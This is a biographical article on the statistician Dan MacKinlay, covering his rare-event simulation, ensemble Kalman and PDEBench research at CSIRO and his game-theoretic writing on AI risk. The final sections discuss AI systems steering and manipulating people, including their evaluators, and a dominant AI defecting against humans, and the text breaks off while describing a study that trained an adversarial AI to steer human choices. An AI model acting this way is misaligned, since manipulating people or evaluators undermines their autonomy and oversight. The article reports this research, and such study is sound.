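# Dan MacKinlay: statistician, CSIRO machine learning researcher and writer on AI risk

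## Education, career and graduate research

Dan MacKinlay is an Australian statistician who has worked on random processes, machine learning for the physical sciences and, most recently, AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what people intend. He is a former research scientist at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. In *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, with the two as managing editors. He also keeps a very large public research notebook.

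The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has defined alignment in nearly the same terms, as building systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". Because this definition concerns what a system tries to do, an aligned system can still fail at its task, and a highly competent one can be misaligned. In *Dan Mackinlay*, his profile at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, MacKinlay said he cares about alignment partly because he wants to go on existing.

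### Degrees and posts

MacKinlay took two degrees at the Australian National University, one in applied mathematics and one in geography, according to CSIRO's staff list *Research Scientists and Postdocs*, which gives no dates. He then earned a master's in statistics at ETH Zürich, which his CSIRO staff page dates to 2015, and a doctorate at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Between degrees, he held an Asialink fellowship in Bandung, Indonesia, as part of a music exchange.

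MacKinlay's doctorate much more likely dates from 2021 than from 2019. The staff page lists a second qualification below the Swiss entry, with only the year 2019 and no degree or university, and it is unclear what this refers to. The bibliographic database CSAuthors, in its entry *Daniel MacKinlay*, dates the thesis, *Essays in simulation and stochastic processes*, to 2021. In February 2020, the engineer Chris Aldrich copied the self-description on MacKinlay's website. According to Aldrich, in *Followed Dan MacKinlay*, MacKinlay was then still "doing a PhD in statistics with Zdravko Botev" at UNSW, though the website may have been out of date.

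At CSIRO he was a research scientist in the Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Future Science Platform, a programme that drew staff from several parts of the agency. He worked with the groundwater modelling team on neural surrogates, neural networks that stand in for a slow physical simulation. His staff page gives his area as model inversion, or working back from the outputs of a simulation to the inputs that produced them. He describes his job as "AI for Science" in his Effective Altruism Forum profile and as geospatial statistics, in Sydney, in a directory of personal "now" pages. Neither description is dated.

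The Alignment Journal places him at Data61, a part of CSIRO that the journal describes as Australia's national information technology laboratory. Neither of the two CSIRO biographies connects him with Data61, but the accounts are compatible. The platform's staff list includes people attached to CSIRO's energy unit, its e-health research centre and Data61, so a scientist could evidently belong to both a unit and the platform.

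None of these biographies gives the date he left. The best clue is the December 2025 version of his notebook's home page, *Welcome to Dan's brain*. In a post listed there, "Hanging out my shingle", he announced that he had declined a job he had pursued for a decade and offered to consult on AI safety from February 2026. The summary on the home page does not identify the job, so it is unclear whether it was a permanent one at CSIRO. The page also lists his unsuccessful application to Open Philanthropy for a career-transition grant, in which he outlined two possible research programmes. One was on the oversight of AI systems, at the University of Technology Sydney. The other was on estimating a measure of a neural network's effective complexity, with the mathematician Daniel Murfet of the research group Timaeus. He was therefore trying to move into alignment before the journal existed, and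 Murfet is now one of its senior editors.

By early September 2026, the journal listed MacKinlay as a former CSIRO scientist. Besides his editorial post, he was a founding member of LAIR2, the Melbourne AI Safety Hub, and a research resident at the London Initiative for Safe AI under PIBBSS, a fellowship programme. His residency and editorship are both connected to Principles of Intelligence, which is the parent organisation of PIBBSS and the journal's fiscal sponsor.

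### The notebook

MacKinlay's notebook, at danmackinlay.name, runs to more than a million words. He describes it as a "higgledy heap of half-finished notebooks and occasional polished essays". In December 2025 the home page listed notes on singular learning theory and the economics of automation alongside notes on clipboard managers, headaches, respirator masks and the Australian federal budget. Each entry has a one-sentence summary in a mock-antique style, usually opening with "Wherein", and tags such as "AI safety", "stochastic processes" and "computers are awful". AI safety was prominent by then, and the newest entries included pieces on how AI systems might manipulate the people who evaluate them and on whether advice to move into AI safety is any good. An entry is good evidence of what he was reading and thinking about, but weaker evidence of a settled opinion, because he publishes notes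 before they are finished and revises them.

### Point processes and the Hawkes model

MacKinlay listed "point process inference" first among his current methods, and branching processes further down, in the self-description that Aldrich copied in 2020. A point process is a random sequence of events in time, such as earthquakes, insurance claims or posts on a social network. A branching process is a random family tree in which each member has a random number of offspring. The Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, is both a point process and a branching process.

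None of MacKinlay's biographies gives the subject of his master's thesis, so it is unclear whether he wrote it on the Hawkes process. In a 2026 forum comment on an abstract model of his own, he suggested adding software "as a self-excitation term", as in a Hawkes process. In an earlier comment, he wondered how far past computing makes later computing more efficient by leading to better algorithms. That question concerns events that trigger further events, for which the Hawkes process is the standard tool.

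Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, define the process through its event rate at time t, given everything that has happened so far:

λ*(t) = λ + Σ μ(t − Tᵢ), summed over all events Tᵢ before t.

The first term, λ, is a constant background rate. Each past event adds μ(s), where s is the time since the event. The most common choice for μ is exponential decay, μ(s) = α·exp(−βs). An event then raises the rate by α at once, and β sets how fast the increase fades. If α = 1.6 per day and β = 2 per day, an event at first adds 1.6 to the daily rate, and after one day the increase has fallen to about 0.22.

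The total area under the decay curve is α/β, here 0.8. This is the branching ratio, η, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. On average, an event that arrives from outside has 0.8 direct offspring, those have 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them, the next generation has 0.512, and so on. The offspring of all generations add up to η/(1 − η) = 0.8/0.2 = 4. Counting the original event, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

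When η is near 1, small changes in it therefore have a large effect on the number of events. The same outside event yields 10 events on average at 0.9, and 20 at 0.95. At 1 or above, the process no longer has a steady long-run rate. Below 1, the long-run rate is λ/(1 − η), so η is the share of all events triggered by other events, which is four out of five in the example.

It is easy to make mistakes when coding the family tree. Laub and colleagues point out that a simulation algorithm in their earlier work produced offspring for the outside events but not for those offspring, and that two later publications repeated the mistake. At a branching ratio of 0.8, that algorithm would produce an average of 1.8 events for each outside event instead of the correct 5.

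The "inference" in MacKinlay's phrase means fitting the model to data. The data usually show only when events happened, not which event set off which. A statistician looks for the values of λ, α and β that make the observed times most probable. In general this means comparing every event with every earlier one, about five billion pairs for 100,000 events. With exponential decay, the current rate already reflects all the relevant history, so a single pass through the data is enough, which partly explains why that choice is so common. Exponential decay does not always suit the subject. Seismologists use a slower, power-law decay because the aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. If the true background rate rises and falls with the seasons, an analyst who treats it as constant may also mistake a busy season for self-excitation.

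### Simulating rare events

The papers from MacKinlay's doctoral years are mostly about a different problem, estimating very small probabilities. *Daniel MacKinlay* lists three: "Logarithmically efficient estimation of the tail of the multivariate normal distribution" (2017), "Fast and accurate computation of the distribution of sums of dependent log-normals" (2019) and a 2020 paper on wireless communications.

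The simplest way to estimate a probability by computer is to simulate the system many times and count how often the event occurs, but this is impractical for rare events because they occur in almost none of the runs. If the true probability is p and the number of runs is N, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), so getting within about 10 per cent takes around 100/p runs. A standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) exceeds 4 with probability of about 0.00003, so estimating that probability takes some 3.2 million draws. It exceeds 8 with probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ draws, far too many to be practical.

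A textbook remedy is importance sampling, which simulates from a different distribution in which the event is common and then corrects for the substitution. The chance of exceeding 4 can be estimated by drawing from a bell curve centred on 4, so that about half of the draws exceed 4. Each such draw x counts for exp(8 − 4x), the ratio of its probability density under the original curve to its density under the shifted one, and every other draw counts for zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of the probability. Reaching 10 per cent accuracy takes about 450 draws, or about 930 for the threshold of 8 with the curve centred there.

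If a single estimate Z has the true probability p as its average, then the average of Z², written E[Z²], is never smaller than p², and the closer it is to p², the less the estimate scatters. An estimator of this kind is called "logarithmically efficient" if log E[Z²] divided by log p² tends to 1 as the event becomes rarer. For plain counting the ratio is only ½, because Z is always 0 or 1 and so E[Z²] equals p. For the shifted bell curve it tends to 1. The relative error of the shifted bell curve still grows as the threshold moves out, but slowly, as the increase from 450 draws to 930 suggests.

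The 2017 paper concerns estimation of this grade for the *multivariate* normal distribution, which describes several correlated quantities at once. A simple shift is not generally enough in this case. The chance that ten correlated variables all exceed their thresholds has no simple formula, and the most likely way for this to happen depends on the correlations and may not be at the corner where each variable just meets its threshold. If the sampling is centred in the wrong place, a few draws with very large weights will dominate the average, so the estimate can look stable for a long time and still be badly wrong.

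The 2019 paper on log-normals covers a closely related subject. A log-normal variable is the exponential of a normal one. In a common model of asset prices, each price is log-normal, so the value of a portfolio is a sum of dependent log-normals. Radio engineers work with the same kind of sum when they add up interfering signals at a receiver. MacKinlay's CSIRO biography lists both quantitative risk management and wireless communications among the applications.

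The key word in the 2020 wireless paper's title is "splitting", which means breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If the event has a probability of one in a million, the analyst might choose five intermediate levels, with the event itself as the sixth, so that a run has about a one-in-ten chance of getting from each level to the next. The method copies and continues the runs that reach a level and stops the others. It then multiplies the fractions that got through the six steps to estimate the event's probability. Its weakness is that poorly chosen levels can lead the surviving runs away from the route by which the event most often happens.

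MacKinlay also researched music, and published "Mosaic Style Transfer Using Sparse Autocorrelograms" at the 2019 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval. Audio mosaicing rebuilds one recording out of short fragments of another, and an autocorrelogram shows how closely a sound resembles delayed copies of itself.

In his CSIRO biography, MacKinlay wrote that he hoped to turn his methods into tools for inference in non-Gaussian stochastic differential equations, with environmental systems in mind. These equations describe quantities that change continuously under random shocks, where the shocks do not follow the bell curve and extreme ones may be fairly common. Inference for such systems is often Bayesian, which means using data to update a probability distribution over unknowns, the prior, to a new one, the posterior. Suppose a hydrologist thinks two values for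 the permeability of an aquifer are equally likely, and the water levels in the wells are three times as probable under the first value as under the second. The posterior probabilities are then 75 and 25 per cent. The calculation is harder for a real aquifer because permeability varies from point to point, and each candidate map of it may need its own run of a slow simulator to determine how probable the well data are.

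## Machine learning for physical simulations at CSIRO

At CSIRO, MacKinlay wrote or co-wrote five papers on slow physical simulations, all giving his affiliation as Data61. Some are about model inversion, and others are about faster substitutes for the simulator. The two subjects are related because inversion usually requires running the simulator many times.

Suppose a chemical is leaking into a river at an unknown place. A simulator can take the amount released along each stretch of the river and compute the concentrations at gauges downstream. An investigator has only the gauge readings and must work backwards to the releases. Several answers may fit, since a small leak just above a gauge can produce the same reading as a large one far upstream. The Bayesian approach is to find a probability distribution over all the possible releases.

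With 100 stretches of river and ten possible release levels in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and an exact calculation would need a simulation of every one. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard approximation, moves step by step through the combinations and mostly visits the probable ones. But each step depends on the one before, so the work is hard to spread over many computers. At ten minutes a run, 10,000 steps take 69 days. An exact formula exists for linear simulators with Gaussian (bell-curve) uncertainties, but it needs the covariance of every pair of unknowns. For a million grid points, that is a table of 10¹² numbers, or about eight terabytes.

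### The ensemble Kalman update

The ensemble Kalman filter, which scientists use with large climate models, often gets by with a hundred runs or so. It starts with an ensemble, a set of guesses drawn from the prior, and runs the simulator once for each guess. It then moves each guess according to how far its simulated observation is from the real one:

x′ = x + K(y − ŷ)

Here x is the guess, ŷ is its simulated observation and y is the real observation. The Kalman gain K is the covariance of the guesses and their simulated observations, divided by the variance of the simulated observations. Suppose x is the release at a single site, with a prior variance of 4, and a gauge measures it directly with a noise variance of 1. The covariance is 4 and the variance of the simulated observations is 4 + 1 = 5, so K = 4/5 = 0.8. If a guess of 3 has a simulated observation of 3.5 and the real reading is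 5, the guess moves by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, to 4.2.

The simulated observation is 3.5 rather than 3 because it must include simulated measurement noise. Across a large ensemble, the update then reduces the variance from 4 to 0.8, the exact Bayesian answer. Without the simulated noise, the variance would fall to 0.16, and the investigator would be far too confident. *An Ensemble Information Filter* (2025) gives a one-variable version of the update that adds this noise to every simulated observation. In a finite ensemble, however, the noise adds error that deterministic versions of the update avoid, according to *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Ensemble Kalman Updates* (2022).

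MacKinlay (2025), in *The Ensemble Kalman Update is an Empirical Matheron Update*, of which he is the sole author, showed that this update is equivalent to a formula well known in geostatistics. The Matheron update applies to two quantities, x and y, that are jointly Gaussian. Draw a pair (x, y) from the prior and compute

x + C_xy C_yy⁻¹(y* − y),

where y* is the real observation, C_xy the covariance of x and y, and C_yy the variance of y. The result is a random draw from the posterior. The proof only has to check the mean and the variance, because these two determine a Gaussian completely. In the river example the new variance is 4 + 0.8² × 5 − 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.8, which agrees with the textbook formula, 4 − 4²/5. Replacing the true means and covariances with those of the ensemble gives the ensemble Kalman update.

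The identity explains why moving the guesses one by one works, though it does not make the filter faster or more accurate. If everything is Gaussian, each moved guess is a draw from the posterior, apart from the error in estimating the covariances. The identity also connects filtering with Gaussian process regression, a flexible way of fitting curves and maps that already uses the Matheron update. In MacKinlay's view, the two fields had made little use of each other's methods. Users of Gaussian process regression might, for example, borrow localisation from the filtering literature. Localisation plays down correlations between distant points because a small ensemble estimates them badly. The paper suggests such exchanges but includes no experiments.

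Anyone coding the update from the paper needs to be careful with the noise, because the paper's ensemble equations compute K by adding the noise variance to the variance of the simulated observations. If those observations already include noise, it is counted twice, and K in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. If they don't, K is right but the variance of the updated ensemble is again 0.16. The identity still holds when the noise is included only once, in the simulated observations.

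For 10,000 readings, inverting the full covariance matrix takes on the order of 10¹² operations, while MacKinlay's formula gives about 10¹⁰ for the filter with 10,000 unknowns and 100 guesses. The Gaussian argument no longer holds exactly when the simulated observations depend nonlinearly on the unknowns. Practitioners use the filter anyway because it often works, though he notes that guarantees are hard to obtain.

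### Gaussian Ensemble Belief Propagation

The standard filter estimates a changing state, such as the concentrations along the river, from a series of observations. A steady leak of unknown size is harder to estimate because it affects the state at every moment. Other problems are more complicated, such as linking ocean and atmosphere models that influence each other, when satellites observe one system and radar observes the other. *Gaussian Ensemble Belief Propagation for Efficient Inference in High-Dimensional, Black-box Systems* (2024) extends the ensemble approach to such problems. MacKinlay is the first author, with Russell Tsuchida, Dan Pagendam and Petra Kuhnert, all of Data61. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

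For the river problem, the method begins with a graph in which the leak q, the concentrations x₁, x₂, … at successive times and the gauge readings y₁, y₂, … each have a node. Other nodes, called factors, represent relations between these variables, such as the simulator step that computes x₂ from x₁ and q. The algorithm draws perhaps 64 values of q from the prior and runs the simulator forward from each, which gives every node an ensemble of 64 values. It then conditions the factors on the real gauge readings and removes the nodes for those readings from the graph.

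The next stage, belief propagation, computes a "message" for each link between a factor and a quantity. The message is a distribution for that quantity, based on the factor and on current beliefs about the factor's other neighbours. Multiplying all the messages that arrive at q gives the belief about the leak. Multiplying Gaussians is easy because their precisions (1 divided by the variance) add. Suppose one message puts the leak at 10 with variance 4, and another puts it at 14 with variance 1. The precisions, 0.25 and 1, add to 1.25, so the combined variance is 0.8. The combined mean is 13.2, much closer to the more precise message. Because the graph has loops, the algorithm repeats the exchange, up to 150 times in the experiments, and the answer is still approximate.

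Ordinary Gaussian belief propagation does the same with full covariance matrices. For D unknowns, its memory use grows with D² and its running time with D³, and it also needs the simulator's derivatives. MacKinlay and colleagues instead write each covariance matrix as V + LLᵀ, where V is diagonal and L has one column for each ensemble member. On a 64 × 64 grid, the full matrix has 16.8 million entries, while V and L together have about 266,000 if the ensemble has 64 members. Inverses and sums of such matrices have a similar form, so the algorithm never needs to write out the full matrix. Sums add columns, which the method can trim. The running time grows only in proportion to D, but also with the cube of the number of neighbours a node has. MacKinlay and colleagues suggest splitting highly connected nodes into chains.

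In the last step, the algorithm shifts and stretches the original ensemble to match the final mean and covariance as closely as it can. The user gets a set of plausible leaks that can go straight into the simulator.

The simplest experiment closely resembles the river problem, though the paper does not make this comparison. A hidden field feeds a substance that drifts and spreads over ten time steps, and noisy sensors record it at only some points. Over 40 runs, the new method recovered the field much more accurately than Gaussian belief propagation. A Laplace approximation, which fits one Gaussian around the most probable answer, was faster than both, and its accuracy fell between theirs. Above about 100 unknowns, both older methods increasingly produced invalid covariance matrices. The new method's accuracy improved quickly as the ensemble grew from 16 to 64 members, and slowly after that.

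The main experiment was to infer the hidden force field that drives a two-dimensional fluid. On a machine limited to 32 gigabytes of memory, Gaussian belief propagation could not finish on grids larger than 32 × 32, or 1,024 unknowns. On a 32 × 32 grid, the new method was faster than Gaussian belief propagation at every viscosity and usually more accurate, but Gaussian belief propagation assigned a higher probability to the true field in smooth, viscous flows. According to the paper, the measured times exaggerate the difference in speed because the software ran the older method's derivative calculations inefficiently. A Monte Carlo method reached the lowest error, but used about 1,000 times as much computation as the new method.

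They also used the method to retrain a neural network that imitates the fluid simulator, treating its 1,590,030 weights as the unknowns. With an ensemble of just 30 and noisy observations from five time steps, the retrained network stayed close to the true flow for the next five steps, while the original soon diverged. This was a demonstration with settings chosen for convenience, and MacKinlay and colleagues did not claim that it would work generally.

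The Gaussian assumption is a serious limit because a Gaussian has only one peak. If a factory at kilometre 2 and another at kilometre 8 explain the gauge readings equally well, the right posterior has two peaks. A Gaussian with the same mean is centred on kilometre 5, where there may be no factory. The ensemble is also limiting, because the final step can only recombine differences already present among the original guesses. The method cannot find a leak pattern unlike any mixture of the 64 starting patterns, so it works best when a few directions of variation account for most of the system's behaviour. The paper also leaves open when the repeated exchange of messages converges.

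### PDEBench

Ensemble methods reduce the number of runs, while neural surrogates, which learn from past simulations, reduce the computation each run needs. *PDEBENCH* (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for comparing these surrogates. MacKinlay was the fourth of seven authors, and the others worked at NEC Labs Europe and the University of Stuttgart. The benchmark has 35 datasets based on 11 partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as heat and flow vary over space and time. The simulations range from a substance drifting along a line to compressible gas in three dimensions.

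PDEBench tests the U-Net, originally an image-processing network; the Fourier neural operator, which represents a field as a sum of waves; and the physics-informed neural network, which learns to satisfy the equation itself. It measures average error and also checks whether the predictions conserve quantities such as mass, satisfy the boundary conditions and reproduce fine detail. These checks matter because a surrogate can have a low average error and still miss the small eddies in a turbulent flow.

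The Fourier operator did best on most measures. It also beat the U-Net in a small inversion test, recovering the starting conditions of four one-dimensional systems. It did badly on sharp fronts, where its error in the finest detail rose a hundredfold. When it was trained on only the first half of a time series, its errors grew steadily through the second half.

One two-dimensional gas simulation took 583 seconds and the trained network took 0.14 seconds, but training took 107,567 seconds. The network therefore has to replace about 185 simulations before it saves time overall, or nearly 1,100 if the 900 or so simulations that supplied the training data also count. An inversion may well need that many runs, but someone who wants a single forecast is better off with the simulator.

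This timing comparison also relies on a weak baseline, a problem that McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found throughout the field in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. A conventional solver can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so a fair test compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Takamoto and colleagues timed the network against the high-precision solver that had generated its training data, and conceded that it was debatable whether their hardware set-up was fair. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid problems and found that 60 had used a weak baseline. When they reran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, the conventional method did better in seven.

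PDEBench has nevertheless become a standard benchmark in the field. *UniFluids* (2026) credits shared datasets, including PDEBench, with enabling "foundation models" for PDEs, which are networks trained on many equations and then adapted to new ones. *NESTOR* (2026) describes one such model, which was pre-trained on 12 datasets, six of them from PDEBench, and ranked first on five of those six. *FD-Bench* (2025) calls PDEBench a significant advance but notes that it reproduced only three baseline methods.

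A more damaging problem is that the shallow-water dataset, nominally 1,000 simulations, contains only 81 distinct ones, according to *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026). If the copies are spread fairly evenly, a random split into 900 for training and 100 for testing puts a copy of almost every test case in the training set, so a network could score well by memorising. Results on that dataset therefore deserve little weight unless the researchers removed the duplicates or, as in the 2026 paper, generated new data. The paper found no such fault in the diffusion-reaction and turbulence data it used.

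All of PDEBench's data come from simulators, so even a perfect score shows only that a network can imitate a simulator. *RealPDEBench* (2026) pairs simulations with real measurements, but so far it covers a limited range of systems.

### Wildfires and coarse simulations

The wildfire paper, *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Data Assimilation and Spatio-Temporal Modelling* (Dabrowski, Pagendam and colleagues, 2022), did use real measurements. It trained networks to track the edge of a fire. MacKinlay was the fifth of eight authors, and the CSIRO platform that employed him funded the work. Each network learns a function of time and place that is negative on burned ground, positive on unburned ground and zero at the fire front. Training penalises the network for breaking the equation that governs how the front moves with the wind, and for missing observed positions of the front.

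A standard network of this type failed to follow a simulated fire when the wind changed abruptly, because it could satisfy the equation more easily by jumping to a different solution. The fix was to also penalise any mismatch between the network's prediction at each moment and a short forecast from the moment before. The simulated fire still reached the far side of an obstacle too soon, as if it had burned straight through.

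They then tested the method on two grass fires that researchers had filmed from overhead near Braidwood, New South Wales. They scored each prediction by dividing the area that the predicted and real burns shared by the area that either covered. On the fire with variable wind, the conventional method scored 0.65, and the network scored 0.74 once it had the observed fire fronts. On the other fire, adding the observations raised the score from 0.72 to 0.84. A Bayesian version, with a probability distribution over the network's weights, also gave 95 per cent intervals for the position of the front, which contained 89.4 per cent of the observed points on the first fire and 93.6 per cent on the second. But the network appears to have been scored on the same fire outlines it was given, so the results are good evidence that it can reconstruct a fire afterwards and weak evidence that it can predict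 where one will go next.

*PC-SRGAN* (Hasan, Behnoudfar and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the computing needed for simulation, by running the simulator on a coarse grid and using a network to fill in the detail. MacKinlay was the third of four authors. The network turns an 8 × 8 grid into a 64 × 64 one. It builds on SRGAN, a method for sharpening photographs in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. PC-SRGAN adds penalties for breaking the physical equation, both inside the grid and at its edges.

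On a standard model of two separating phases, the penalties cut the mean squared error from 0.0111 to 0.0041. On one measure of image quality, the new network outperformed SRGAN with only 13 per cent of the training data. Restarting the simulator from the sharpened grids and running it for another 100 steps produced errors at least ten times smaller than restarting it from SRGAN's output. This result is more useful than image quality for anyone who wants to continue the simulation.

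The gains depend on careful tuning. When Hasan and colleagues made the interior physics penalty 1,000 times heavier, image quality fell below that of plain SRGAN. They tested only two equations, and they compared their method with SRGAN and its successor, ESRGAN, both designed for photographs, but not with earlier networks that also used physics. MacKinlay's biography in the paper gives his field as machine learning for the physical sciences but already lists AI safety among the applications.

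## Writing on AI risk and game theory

In his Future of Life Institute profile, MacKinlay compares the arrival of powerful AI to that of a new species. He argues that more cognitively powerful organisms have reshaped ecosystems before, and that machines that match or exceed human abilities would enter the most interconnected world yet. He does not want people to "go the way of megafauna", the large animals that died out as humans spread.

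The analogy is a reason for caution, but MacKinlay uses game theory to explain how a conflict between people and AI would unfold. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. He says that as long as people and AI systems play repeated games, they can find "arbitrarily good Nash equilibria". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. But in a one-shot game, a dominant agent has no reason to cooperate.

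MacKinlay presents game theory as a complement to singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) uses singular learning theory to relate an AI model's training data to the structures that form inside the model. Game-theoretic models include little detail about what is inside an agent, so they can apply to many kinds of AI. MacKinlay thinks researchers have under-explored them and that he may have an advantage in working on them.

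It is unclear when he became interested in AI risk, as neither the profile nor his post *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* (2025) describes a turning point. Opponent shaping means learning a strategy that accounts for how one's actions change what the other player learns. He wrote the post to teach himself the subject, said that reinforcement learning was not his field, and told readers to "expect errors".

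### Why independent learners defect

The post starts from the prisoner's dilemma. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* uses a version in which two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so two self-interested players in a single round each serve two years instead of one.

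Repeating the game allows players to retaliate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player leads to a total sentence of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 years. Always defecting is worse, because it brings no sentence in the first round but two years in every later one, for a weighted total of 18 years.

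Two standard reinforcement learning agents nevertheless almost always learn to defect. Each agent learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than usual. At the start, both play more or less at random, and neither responds to what the other has done. Defecting against such a player saves a year every time and brings no retaliation, so both learn to do it. After that, an agent that tries cooperating serves three years instead of two and soon goes back to defecting. Each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, so its learning rule ignores how its own behaviour affects what the other learns.

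This worries MacKinlay because he expects learning systems to face harder versions of the same problem in automated trading, traffic routing and the management of shared resources.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the opponent as a learner. In MacKinlay's account, an agent called Dan imagines that his opponent, Alice, is about to take one ordinary learning step. He then adjusts his strategy to do as well as possible after that step. An ordinary learner maximises its expected long-run reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two strategies. A LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step Dan imagines Alice taking.

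Alice's next learning step depends on Dan's strategy. If he becomes more likely to answer defection with defection, that step will make her more cooperative. LOLA counts this as a benefit of retaliating, which ordinary learning ignores. Two LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because it involves second derivatives, which describe how each of Dan's parameters alters the effect of each of Alice's. Two networks with a million parameters each have 10¹² such pairs of parameters. Estimates of these effects from sampled games are also noisy, and Dan needs either Alice's parameters or a good model of her strategy. MacKinlay thinks that much transparency is implausible in most interesting cases.

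Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to do without the second derivatives. Their method uses the "advantage" of an action, which is how much better it is than the average result from the same situation. In the learning rule, Dan replaces his own advantage with

A* = A(own) + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × A(opponent).

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the prison example, and β sets the strength of the shaping term. An advantage from k rounds ago has weight γᵏ in the sum.

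Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for Dan and +1 for Alice. If the only previous round had an advantage of +2 for Dan, then A* = −0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 1 = 1.12. The rule makes him more likely to cooperate, although cooperating leaves him worse off in this round. If the previous round's advantage was −2, A* is −2.12 and he becomes much less likely to cooperate.

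The rule depends on the previous round because Alice learns from what follows her moves. If Dan treats her well after a round that went well for him, he raises the long-run value of whatever she did in that round, and she becomes more likely to do it again. Dan therefore reciprocates even though he is pursuing only his own reward.

The derivation assumes that each agent learns to maximise its own return and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return). Dan must also see Alice's rewards to estimate her advantages. MacKinlay notes that Dan cannot easily check this estimate, which could be badly wrong if Alice has a better algorithm or information that he lacks.

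MacKinlay gives the formula correctly but overstates its connection with LOLA. He writes that, under "reasonable assumptions", LOLA's approach is equivalent to the new one. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA has a shaping term of a similar form. Their proof also requires the policy gradients for different actions and situations to be orthonormal, which roughly means that learning about one case does not disturb the others. Neural networks reuse parameters across situations, so they do not generally meet this condition.

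### Equal agents

MacKinlay concludes that equally capable agents can learn stable cooperation, and he is mildly hopeful that states and businesses could too. The experiments support his conclusion for simulated agents. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In a bargaining game, two agents bid for items they valued differently. Ordinary agents bid high for everything and did badly against each other. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well together, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and avoided exploitation by an opponent that always bid the maximum.

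The largest test was Commons Harvest, a video game in which seven agents eat apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy agents can destroy the supply. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and no other method exceeded 0.94. As is usual for this contest, these scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

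In this experiment, five Advantage Alignment agents played alongside two exploiters. MacKinlay misdescribes it as two opponent-shaping agents getting five others to preserve the apples. The result shows that a cooperative majority can do well despite a greedy minority. Nobody tested whether two cooperative agents could reform five greedy ones, which would be much more encouraging.

He also argues that the race to out-model an opponent ends quickly. In the original LOLA experiments, an agent that anticipated another LOLA agent's learning gained no significant advantage over ordinary LOLA. He infers from this that powerful AI systems would probably settle into "Mutually Assured Shaping", in which trying to dominate another shaper is not worthwhile.

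That is too much to conclude from one comparison, and an earlier result counts against it. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), a 2022 method that plans across many of its opponent's learning steps instead of one. It exploited both LOLA and ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Even against a learner that could see its next strategy and prepare a near-optimal response, M-FOS served an average of 0.71 years a round, less than the one year each player serves when both cooperate. It always punished defection but didn't always reward cooperation, though it usually did, so its opponent's best response was to keep cooperating on unfair terms. Two M-FOS agents did cooperate with each other, which supports MacKinlay's view of equals. But according to the foundation's article, still more powerful methods could probably exploit M-FOS in turn, and then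 the agents would no longer be equals.

His claim about "arbitrarily good" equilibria has a similar weakness. Repeated play allows good equilibria if the players do not know which round will be the last, but it also allows bad ones. If both players always defect, each serves 20 discounted years, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Advantage Alignment would not help them, because Duque and colleagues prove that it leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but it applies to mutual defection as well as cooperation. "Arbitrarily good" is also too strong, since no equilibrium can give both prisoners less than a year per round.

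In a forum comment, MacKinlay recommended an essay by George Hosu on why countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race in the same way to build biological ones. The same governments dealt with each other repeatedly in both cases, so repeated interaction alone cannot explain the difference.

Whether the game stays a repeated one also matters for people facing a much stronger AI. The megafauna in MacKinlay's analogy had no later round in which to retaliate. His hope therefore depends on people keeping enough power that an AI would lose something by betraying them, and the equilibrium argument gives no reason to expect that they will.

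### Steering people

MacKinlay is more pessimistic about unequal agents. He expects AI systems to model people far better than people can model them, and to rehearse against their models of people millions of times. His main evidence is an experiment reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). The CSIRO platform where he worked partly funded the research, and CSIRO lists two of the three researchers as members of Data61.

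The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple games. They then trained a second AI system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and finally tested the adversary on people recruited online.

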